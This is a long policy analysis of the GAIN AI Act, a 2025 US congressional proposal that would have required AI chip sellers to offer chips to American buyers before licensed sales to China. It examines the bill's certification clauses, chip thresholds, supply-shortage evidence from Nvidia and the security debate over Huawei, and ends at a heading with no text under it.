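# The GAIN AI Act and the argument for serving American AI chip buyers first

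## What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025) was a proposal in the United States Congress to put American buyers of advanced AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. A company seeking permission to sell these chips to China, or to certain other countries that the US government regards as security risks, would have had to certify that Americans had the chance to buy them first and that the sale would not delay American orders. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered it in September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Members of Congress routinely attach measures that might struggle to pass on their own to the NDAA, because it nearly always becomes law. The Senate included the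 act in the version of the NDAA it passed that October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December.

### The rules it would have changed

Training a large AI model, or running one for many users, takes vast numbers of multiplications at once. Developers do this work on AI accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic. *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, connects these chips with uses from language processing to autonomous systems. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design most of the accelerators on the open market but do not manufacture them. Nvidia's data sheet for its H100, for example, lists a production process belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Many of these chips therefore never pass through the United States. American export rules still apply to them,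 because the rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the agency in charge. It keeps a list of controlled items with both civilian and military uses, and sellers must apply for a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted destination. BIS reviews some applications case by case. Others face a presumption of denial, though BIS can still approve them, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

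The list covers AI chips by numerical measures, mainly total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. A chip that does 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,400, using the conversion in arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS based its thresholds on these two measures in October 2023, in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after Nvidia had sold China chips that fell just below the earlier limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the H20 as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance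 and density.

By autumn 2025 the H20 was the strongest Nvidia accelerator that China could legally buy. The more powerful H200 and the newer Blackwell generation remained off limits. BIS began requiring a licence to export the H20 in the spring, then in the summer approved sales of both the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15% of the proceeds to the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

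The Bureau of Industry and Security had also issued a much wider scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It exempted 18 close partners from licensing, capped the computing power most other countries could import, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its compliance date of 15 May 2025. Critics such as the think tank CSIS, in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, soon likened the Banks and Warren proposal to it.

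### The certification, clause by clause

The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025), starts by requiring a licence to export an "advanced integrated circuit", or any product containing one, to any country outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 of the export regulations. Those groups include most of Washington's close partners, such as Britain, Germany and Japan. The requirement also covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country.

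The priority certification is part of the licence application only when the chips are going to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, or to a "country of concern". SA 3714 defines a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence assesses is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility of an embargoed state. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, seems to fit. Because the definition depends on an intelligence assessment, a seller could not simply look up which countries qualify.

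For those destinations, the applicant must certify that "United States persons", which in law include companies and universities, had a right of first refusal. Once the seller decides to make the deal, it must post a notice that Americans can see, stating that it intends to sell and on what terms, including price and quantity. It must then wait at least 15 business days. During that time, any American buyer may ask for all or part of the lot, and the seller must prefer that buyer to the foreign one. The American buyer has to match the price and other terms the foreign customer agreed to, apart from quantity.

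The applicant must also certify three things about its wider business:

- It has no current backlog of American requests for the chip "or a comparable circuit or product".
- It cannot foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing the production-line capacity available for American customers.
- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives Americans.

If the certification is missing, BIS "shall deny the application". BIS could still refuse a sale with a complete certification on security grounds. A false certification would not trigger automatic denial. SA 3714 instead makes false statements subject to penalties, which BIS would have to set out in regulations within 90 days, along with record-keeping duties and a method for determining whether a sale would create a backlog.

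The same regulations would set up an online portal where sellers post their intended sales and American buyers submit requests. BIS would have to let buyers pool small requests to match the quantity on offer, which matters for start-ups and university laboratories that could not buy a whole shipment themselves.

The backlog test covers only the applicant's own orders. Because the licence requirement extends to products containing the chips, the applicant might be a server maker or distributor with no American customers waiting, even while Nvidia had a long queue. Such a firm could truthfully certify that it had no backlog. It would have more trouble with the clause on production capacity, which isn't limited to the applicant's own production lines.

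### Which chips the amendment covered

A chip counts as advanced under SA 3714 if it meets any of the tests below. The H20 figures come from the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, except density, which assumes a chip area of about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's.

| Test in SA 3714 | H20 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
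| TPP of 2,400 or more, with density of 1.6 or more | TPP 2,368, density about 2.9 | No |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 3.2 or more | TPP 2,368, density about 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 900 GB/s | No |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth together of 1,700 GB/s or more | 4,900 GB/s | Yes |

The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 times 16, or 2,368, about 32 points below the limit. The H20 therefore falls outside the tests that follow BIS's 2023 thresholds, as Nvidia intended, but the bandwidth tests easily cover it. A bill based only on processing performance would have left out the Nvidia chip that prompted most of the argument. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate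 at which it exchanges data with other chips. The H20 is good at inference, the running of a finished model, largely because its memory is fast. SemiAnalysis put one of Nvidia's China chips more than 20% ahead of the H100 at inference with language models.

The figure of 4,800, which often comes up in discussion of the act, appears in the "sense of Congress" that opens SA 3714, a statement of opinion that creates no legal duty. The senators declare in it that demand for chips far exceeds supply, that sales to embargoed countries take up capacity Americans could use, and that Commerce should deny export licences for the most powerful chips, including those that score 4,800 or above. The H100 scores about 15,800. The operative clauses repeat none of this, so if SA 3714 had become law as written, BIS could have licensed an H100 for China, provided the seller filed the certificate.

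### A sale of 10,000 chips

Whether this amounts to a ban depends on which clause applies. Suppose a seller agrees to send 10,000 chips to a Chinese buyer. It posts the price and quantity, and within the 15 business days an American start-up asks for 500 at that price. The seller must sell it those 500, but the right of first refusal would not stop the seller from sending the other 9,500 to China. Twenty such orders would take all 10,000, but every diverted chip would go to an American customer willing to pay for it.

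Now suppose that a different American company ordered 200 comparable chips months ago and is still waiting. It does not want the chips on the portal and never responds to the notice. The seller still has a backlog, so it cannot truthfully sign the certificate, and without the certificate BIS must refuse the licence for all 9,500 remaining chips. The seller could free the shipment by filling the order for 200, if it has the chips, but in a real shortage another American order would probably be waiting behind it.

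This is why descriptions of the bill differ so much. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* called it a right of first refusal and "not an export ban", which accurately describes the notice and the 15-day period. Senator Banks said more bluntly, in remarks quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), that companies could not export the chips to China "if there is a backlog or demand" for them at home. When supply is plentiful, the act only requires a seller to give public notice and wait three weeks, but it effectively bans sales to China for as long as American customers are queuing for comparable chips.

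The capacity clause has a similar effect. Two chips from the same factory line use the same production slots, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to certify that a large Chinese order would take nothing from Americans, even with no order overdue. The test in SA 3714 is whether the seller can "foresee" such an effect, with no time limit or standard of reasonableness. The amendment also leaves "comparable" undefined, so it is unclear whether an unfilled order for an H200 would be a reason to hold back H20s. The two are of the same generation, but nobody training a large model would treat them as substitutes. BIS might have had to settle this in its regulations, and its decision would have mattered more than most of the statute's wording.

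### Allies would not have had to queue

The act would have put American buyers ahead of buyers in countries of concern, though some early coverage said it put them ahead of every foreign buyer. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* (2025), said that this included allies. The mistake is understandable, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, announced it in similar terms. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, wrote of serving US customers before selling chips "abroad". By October, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, he had narrowed this to "countries of concern".

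Under SA 3714, a British or Japanese buyer would have needed no licence under the act and so no certificate. A buyer in Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, which are outside the exempt groups, would have needed a licence, but the seller would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first. Only sales to embargoed countries and countries of concern would have required both a licence and a certificate. *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported this correctly in the first week of September. Under the definition of a country of concern, however, a friendly state outside the exempt groups could also have fallen under the certification requirement if US intelligence judged that it meant to host, for example, a Chinese listening post.

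### How the versions differed

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, drafted a companion for the House's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Its certification has the same wording, but its chip definition is wider. The definition covers everything BIS already controls as an advanced chip or a computer containing one, plus anything "functionally equivalent", and adds a test for a TPP of 4,800 or more at any density. This test closes a small gap in SA 3714, whose two processing tests miss a chip package with a TPP of 4,800 spread over more than 3,000 square millimetres because its density is below 1.6. A design that large would almost certainly have enough memory bandwidth to be covered anyway. The amendment also states that the exemption for partner countries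 would not weaken any other licence rule.

In the Senate, the act's text went into the package offered by Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, and appeared on page 80, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The engrossed bill, the official copy of what the Senate passed, is the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), dated 9 October. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it had the same requirements as the GAIN AI Act, and *"America First" for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, described a "Certification of Priority" under the heading that SA 3714 uses. In Washington Technology's summary, however, sellers promise not to sell to "competing countries". That cannot be a fair reading of SA 3714, whose certificate is meant to allow some sales to China. The summary may be compressing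 a condition in a related amendment, S.Amdt. 3505. According to the Congressional Research Service, that amendment would also require the exporter to certify that the chip will not be used to compete with Americans outside the buyer's home market. The passed text may have included that condition too.

The larger changes came on 6 November, when Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the proposal as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill has no sense of Congress, so it drops the call to deny licences at 4,800. It also replaces the worldwide licence requirement with one for any entity that is located in a country of concern, or has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters there. The new requirement applies to fewer countries, but it covers a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, which the amendment's certification had missed. Countries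 of concern are now those in two existing groups of the export regulations, plus Hong Kong and Macau, about two dozen by the count in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*.

Several revisions seem to address industry complaints. The bill excludes chips "not designed or marketed for data centers". Under SA 3714's numerical thresholds alone, a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285, would have counted as an advanced chip. Sellers no longer have to publish prices, customer names or delivery schedules. An American who asks for chips has to take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days, so a rival could not delay a sale by requesting chips it did not intend to buy. If several Americans want the same chips, federal officials may not choose among them.

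The bill would also have let American cloud companies that qualified as a "trusted United States person" ship chips without certain existing licences to any country that is not a country of concern, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. This would have benefited firms building data centres in the Gulf, even if they sold no chips. To qualify, a company would have needed security measures against diversion and regular audits. Entities from countries of concern could have owned no more than 10% of it, and it could not have put the majority of its computing power outside the United States.

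Moolenaar's stand-alone bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which LegisLetter lists as *H.R. 5885*. It is close to the Senate's version, but it gives BIS 120 days rather than 90 to write the regulations and does not expressly protect pricing and other commercial details.

The definition of a backlog is the most important revision for deciding whether the bill sets a priority or a ban. In the Senate's stand-alone bill, a request counts only if the buyer has documented it through a purchase order, a contract or another normal commercial form stating quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller cannot fill it within standard lead times. But the definition refers to "a request", in the singular, so one overdue order would still be enough to block a sale of any size. The bill also ties "comparable" to chips with a "substantially similar production process,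 infrastructure, or supply", which arguably makes a late Blackwell order count against an H20 sale if the two draw on the same scarce factory capacity. The seller's forecast has to cover only the next 12 months and be reasonable given what the seller knows, including what it has told its investors. A chip company that had said on an earnings call that it was sold out would have had some trouble certifying the opposite to BIS.

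## Does a chip sold to China cost an American buyer a chip?

The economic case for the GAIN AI Act is that American buyers want more advanced chips than they can get, and that chips made for China use production capacity that could serve those buyers. Chipmakers will not put Americans first unless they are required to, the argument goes, so the law should require it.

The first two steps come from the opening findings of the U.S. Senate text, SA 3714, which also state that Americans wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. The findings cover the third step in less detail. They attribute American shortages to sales to China but don't explain why a company would prefer a Chinese customer to an American one.

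Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote in a joint letter to Senate leaders that regular backlogs push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. They proposed to "sequence supply" so that American orders came first. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further in a statement that MacKenzie published: "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use". That is true only if the factories are full and the exported chip uses capacity that could have made one for an American buyer. Neither the findings nor the letter names an American customer whose order was delayed by a sale to China.

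### The evidence in 2025

The letter's evidence of a shortage was that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had told investors "Everything's sold out." The quotation leaves out that Huang was describing market talk. His words in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) were "the buzz is everything's sold out". But he also said that large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another and that start-ups were "really scrambling" for it, so on balance the call supports the letter's case.

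The 12-month figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst on the same call put the time from starting a silicon wafer to finishing a rack of servers at 12 months. If a product takes a year to make, customers will book it about a year ahead even when the factories have spare capacity.

Nvidia denied any shortage of the older chips. In a statement of 2 September, reprinted in TheFly's *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*, it said that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that Nvidia itself could fill new orders for both "without delay". A start-up looking to rent could therefore find nothing available while Nvidia had chips to sell. Nvidia made no such promise about Blackwell, the chip most large buyers wanted. It said only that H20 sales had no effect on the supply of its other products.

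Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* reports Nvidia's response to the bill. The company said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that Congress was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said in July 2025 that he saw "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, according to CSIS.

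Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass answered the claim that there was no shortage by arguing that, if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order and then sell to China, so the act would cost it almost nothing. This is a good answer if officials can tell a shortage from a normal backlog of orders. The groups also cited reports that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of high-end Nvidia chips into China in three months. That shows Chinese demand for the same hardware, but the certification would not have affected those sales because smugglers do not apply for export licences.

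Nvidia's supporters also pointed to the difference in quality between the chips. Chinese buyers could legally get only the H20, while Americans could buy the full H100, the H200 or Blackwell. For this reason, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* called the company's position "technically true". No American was losing an H100 to a Chinese buyer with a licence. But the bill's sponsors were complaining about factory capacity, and a weaker chip can use as much of that as a stronger one.

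### What the chips have in common

TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory, made of chips stacked so that the processor can fetch data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a single unit. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging limits the number of finished accelerators.

The overlap is greatest in wafers. The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and use the same TSMC process, and Blackwell uses a close relative of it. If the H20's processor is as large as the H100's, it uses as much of a wafer but has about 15% of the TPP. However, the H20 has 41% fewer active cores, so Nvidia could in principle make some from processors with too many faults to sell as H100s. Those would need no extra wafers, though they would still need memory and packaging.

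All three products also need high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers, though of different generations. Packaging is harder to judge because Blackwell uses a newer variant than Hopper, so a packaging line that stopped making H20s could not necessarily switch to Blackwell immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass wrote that China-bound chips draw on the same memory, substrates (the bases on which the parts sit) and packaging lines. The articles they cited address whether packaging was scarce, but the groups gave no specifics on how far the products shared it. Nvidia did not explain its flat denial either. The groups are probably right about memory and wafers, and partly right about packaging.

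Even when Chinese and American orders use the same inputs, how many chips Americans lose to a Chinese order depends on where the chips come from. Suppose a packaging line can finish 1,000 accelerators a quarter, and every chip takes one of those 1,000 places. Americans want 1,200 chips a quarter, and a Chinese company wants 100.

| Source of the 100 chips for China | What Americans receive | American chips displaced |
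|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock that no American wants | 1,000 | None |
| New production on the full line | 900 | 100 every quarter |
| New production, with the line growing by 100 places after a year | 900 for four quarters, then 1,000 | 400 in all, then none |

The last row assumes that the supplier expands capacity because of the Chinese order. But 200 American orders are already unfilled, so the supplier has a strong reason to expand without China. If it is already expanding as fast as it can, Chinese demand doesn't speed it up, and the added capacity would otherwise have gone to Americans. Exports then keep displacing American orders until supply meets total demand. The numbers also depend on how much packaging each chip needs. If an American buyer's chip needs twice as much as the Chinese one, 100 exports displace only 50 American chips.

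On Nvidia's August 2025 call, finance chief Colette Kress said the company had enough H20 supply ready to ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter and could build more if orders came. Selling the existing stock to China would have taken little supply from other buyers. There was some demand elsewhere, though, as Nvidia had just sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Building more H20s is harder to reconcile with the claim that H20 sales had no effect on anything else.

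Kress said in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025) that the large Chinese orders "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China. So H20 sales to China were taking very few chips from American buyers while Congress was debating the bill. Larger sales could have taken many more. Huang had estimated in August that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there, which was more than its entire revenue for the quarter it was reporting. New production on that scale would almost certainly have made some buyers wait.

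The act would have handled unsold stock badly. Even if no American buyer had accepted an offer of the chips, one overdue order for a comparable chip would have blocked their sale to China. The stand-alone Senate bill of November 2025 ties "comparable" to similar production or supply, but a chip already in a warehouse no longer needs either. Applying this backlog test only to new production would have suited the supply argument better.

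### Who is waiting

SA 3714's findings list small businesses, start-ups and universities among the buyers who should be in the best position to use AI. The customers who plan furthest ahead are much larger. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million Nvidia processors by the second quarter of fiscal 2029, and that every major cloud company had already ordered the new Vera Rubin generation. The largest cloud companies brought in $49 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter. All other customers brought in $40 billion, and revenue from them was growing faster. That growth can't all be attributed to small buyers, because the group includes foreign customers and specialist AI cloud companies, some of which sell capacity to the largest cloud companies.

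Many start-ups rent computing power and never order a chip from Nvidia. The start-up scrambling for capacity in Huang's 2025 account would not appear in Nvidia's order book, so its wait would not count as a backlog. It could ask for part of a batch of chips bound for China, but it would need the cash, servers and a building with enough electricity to run them. SA 3714's provision for pooling small requests would have solved only the problem of minimum quantities.

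A large cloud company has all of these and could use the same right to buy the whole lot. The November bill bars officials from choosing among American buyers, so the seller chooses. It also drops the instructions to build a portal and let small buyers pool their requests. Start-ups might still gain if the cloud company rented them the extra capacity, but it could also keep the chips for its own products.

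Small buyers that order directly might get more from the backlog clause. A seller hoping to close a large Chinese deal would have a strong reason to fill a university's overdue order for 64 chips, since that order could hold up the whole deal. The clause would also protect a very large buyer waiting for 100,000 chips, but that order would take longer to fill.

It is uncertain whether Nvidia would neglect American customers without such a rule. Immediate profits give it little reason to, since Kress said in August 2026 that the Hopper chips it was then shipping earned lower margins than the rest of the business. But a company may accept lower margins to stay in a large market, and Nvidia had been openly lobbying for permission to sell Blackwell in China. The third step of the supply argument therefore depends mostly on a guess about how Nvidia would weigh immediate profits against its position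 in China.

### When an order becomes a backlog

SA 3714 does not define "backlog." Taken literally, the word could include an order that a customer placed yesterday for delivery next year. A company whose customers routinely order a year ahead would then always have a backlog and could never sell to China.

The November bill counts only requests that the seller cannot fill within "commercially standard" lead times. This is much better, but the count now depends on which lead times BIS treats as standard. Suppose that 12 months is normal, demand jumps, and every seller starts quoting 18. An American who orders in January of one year receives the chips in July of the next. If BIS bases the standard on current quotes, that order is on time and the shortage is not counted. If it uses a calmer year, the order is six months late, but BIS has to defend its choice of year. Nvidia sells such a large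 share of these chips that its own delays could become the standard.

A critique published by Brookings describes problems the seller could face. A company that estimates its delivery times cautiously could clash with regulators who consider shorter times standard. Trouble at an outside factory could cause a backlog that the chip company could not prevent. And the seller's 12-month forecast would be easy to criticize after a shortage began.

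Supporters could reply that SA 3714 directed BIS to write "metrics and procedures" for this purpose, but those covered only whether a sale *would create* a backlog or reduce capacity. The amendment gave no similar instruction for deciding whether a backlog already existed. The November bill defines a backlog itself and calls for BIS guidance after public comment. Its test for the seller's forecast is what the seller knew, and the penalties it calls for are for misrepresentation and concealment. An honest forecast that turned out wrong should therefore be safe, which deals with most of the worry about hindsight. Disputes over lead times would remain. BIS could have treated an order as late once it missed its contracted delivery date, but sellers would then have had a reason to promise later dates.

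### The shortage in late 2026

Nvidia has since conceded most of the first step. On Nvidia's August 2026 call, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028, and described this as a "supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100%. So for every $100 of sales in the current year, Nvidia expected to supply about $170 the next year against demand for about $200, a shortfall of about 15%. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year.

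The position had eased only slightly by December. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October, up 110% in a year, and raised its growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). On 1 December Kress said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026). These figures cover customers worldwide, so they do not show how long Americans were waiting. But after telling investors that demand exceeded supply, Nvidia would have found it very hard to sign the November bill's certificate.

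Kress voiced more concern about memory than about any other input. She described "extreme pricing conditions", blamed much of the scarcity on the AI build-out, and expected Nvidia's gross margin to drop from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. The H200 and its successors all need high-bandwidth memory, so memory is where Chinese and American orders are most likely to compete. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, including power, memory and wafers, he declined, saying the "entire supply chain is challenged".

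Yet the few H200 sales to China that Washington was licensing by then made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. If China took 1% of sales in fiscal 2028, it would account for $1.70 of every $170 sold, against a shortfall of $30. Ending those sales would close about 6% of the gap. The figure could be somewhat higher, because low-margin chips may use more memory and packaging for each dollar of revenue. In its own forecast, Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

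More chips would also do little for an American company that lacked the space or power to run them. In October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power, not really chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that month that power might be the bottleneck but that "at some point, it may move to chips". Brookings quotes both executives and discloses that their companies are donors.

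By August 2026 the bottleneck had moved at least partly from chips to land, power and buildings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that these often had to be secured two or three years ahead. Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* quotes the company calling this work "the next critical phase" of the build-out. But chips were still short too. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that every cloud the company served was using its chips to the full, and Nvidia could not make enough new ones. Which shortage mattered varied from buyer to buyer.

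A shortage of power also makes old chips less attractive. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin handles 30 times as much work per megawatt as the best Blackwell systems, so a company with a fixed supply of electricity has little reason to use it on an older chip like the H200. The company might welcome the sale of H200s to China but still want their memory to go into newer chips instead.

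## Would the rule have made the United States safer or weaker?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act also had a security argument, most of which does not depend on a chip shortage in the United States. AI developers in China are short of computing power, and Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to change that soon. American chips therefore add to what Chinese companies, and potentially the Chinese military, can do with AI. If the United States withholds those chips while its own companies keep buying, it keeps its lead.

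Several former officials put this case to Congress in autumn 2025 in a letter supporting the bill. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* names among the signatories Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and David Feith and Chris McGuire, who both worked at the National Security Council. Some Chinese commentators accept the premise. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp in China that wants to buy the best American processors because the country would otherwise fall well behind.

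### How much computing power American chips would add

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a country's lead in chips compounds, because better products bring in revenue that pays for more research. In its view, the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much Chinese companies would buy and whether developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but the H200 does not. The 21-to-49 range is too high as a starting point because smugglers were already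 supplying China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the actual American lead at the time much lower, though still at least nine to one.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. McGuire wrote that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Sales of 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029.

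But the chip on sale while Congress debated the bill was the H20, and how much it would have helped China depends on whether it was used for training or inference. Processing power usually limits training, and the H200 has more than six times as much as the H20, so a million H20s would add about as much as 150,000 H200s. Memory bandwidth usually limits inference, and by that measure a million H20s would be worth about 830,000 H200s. H20 sales therefore gave little reason to worry about China training a frontier model, but a good deal more reason to worry about it running AI on a large scale.

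### Two arguments that lead to different laws

If Americans had 10 units of computing power, China had 1, and Nvidia had 1 more to sell, selling it to China would cut the American lead from 10-to-1 to 5-to-1. Selling it to a Japanese buyer would leave the lead at 10-to-1, and selling it to an American buyer would raise it to 11-to-1. Almost all the security benefit comes from keeping the unit out of China, and very little from who gets it instead. Anyone mainly concerned with the American lead should therefore want a ban on sales to China, or at least a cap, regardless of how many Americans are waiting to buy.

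The act would have tied the restriction to unfilled American orders. If chips were plentiful and no American buyer was waiting, the certification would not have stopped a company from selling a million of them to China. The rule would therefore have been weakest when the industry could supply China with the most chips.

The supply argument has the opposite problem, because a chip sold in London is as unavailable to American buyers as one sold in Shanghai. Carson's remark that the US cannot use any chip sold abroad, which Tom's Hardware also printed, applies to both. Yet Carson signed the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter assuring senators that the act "places no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies. A law aimed only at scarcity would have made buyers in those countries wait behind Americans too.

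The act restricted only sales that were objectionable on both grounds, because the buyer was in a rival country and an American wanted the chip. That probably made it easier to vote for than a ban. President Trump had just approved H20 sales, so a Republican senator who voted to forbid them would have been openly overruling him. Letting Americans buy first sounded more like fairness. It could also bring together people with different priorities, such as Pottinger, a China specialist, and Oren Cass of American Compass, who works mainly on economic policy. In a shortage like that of 2026, the backlog clause would have come close to the ban that the security camp wanted, but under this compromise the protection would lapse once supply caught up.

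### Would Chinese buyers have turned to Huawei?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the opposition. In a post that Akin Gump summarises, he warned that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei unless its companies could sell more widely. Opponents fear that a Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips. Developers would then write their software for Huawei's hardware, and Huawei would sell the hardware and software together abroad. CSIS quotes Sacks's example of a bad outcome, in which the "Global South" is running on Huawei systems and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in five years.

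Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China capable chips, but not their best, to weaken China's incentive to develop its own. Huang still agreed in April 2026, saying in an interview that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

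McGuire and the Institute for Progress replied that Huawei's sales were limited by manufacturing capacity, not demand. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, selling H200s to China adds to China's supply of AI chips without displacing Huawei's. The institute also expected Beijing to sustain demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules, whatever Washington did.

Events in 2026 mostly support that reply. Washington opened the way to H200 sales in January and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) put the American limit at 100,000 chips per company. Beijing then restricted imports. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 by November, while about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending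 Beijing's approval.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Kress then said shipments had stopped, without explaining why. Huang had once estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year.

It is hard to blame American restrictions for driving these customers to Huawei when their own government was holding up the chips. A defender of Sacks could answer that Beijing had learned from years of American controls not to depend on Nvidia, and that the GAIN AI Act would have given it another reason not to. The 2026 figures can't rule this out. They also count against McGuire's judgement that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because Beijing also restricted the better chips Washington offered.

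Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% to 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the resulting market shares. At that pace Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips in the year, slightly more than McGuire's middle estimate of 1 million but far below the aggressive estimate of 2 million. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported that Chinese designers together had passed half of their home market by July, but that Nvidia still led in training frontier models.

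Counting chips also overstates Huawei's strength, because the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much processing power as more than eight months of Huawei's shipments, even if every chip Huawei shipped was a 910C. Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power for the sake of independence. If it changed its mind, American licensing decisions would matter much more.

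### Lower prices and older chips

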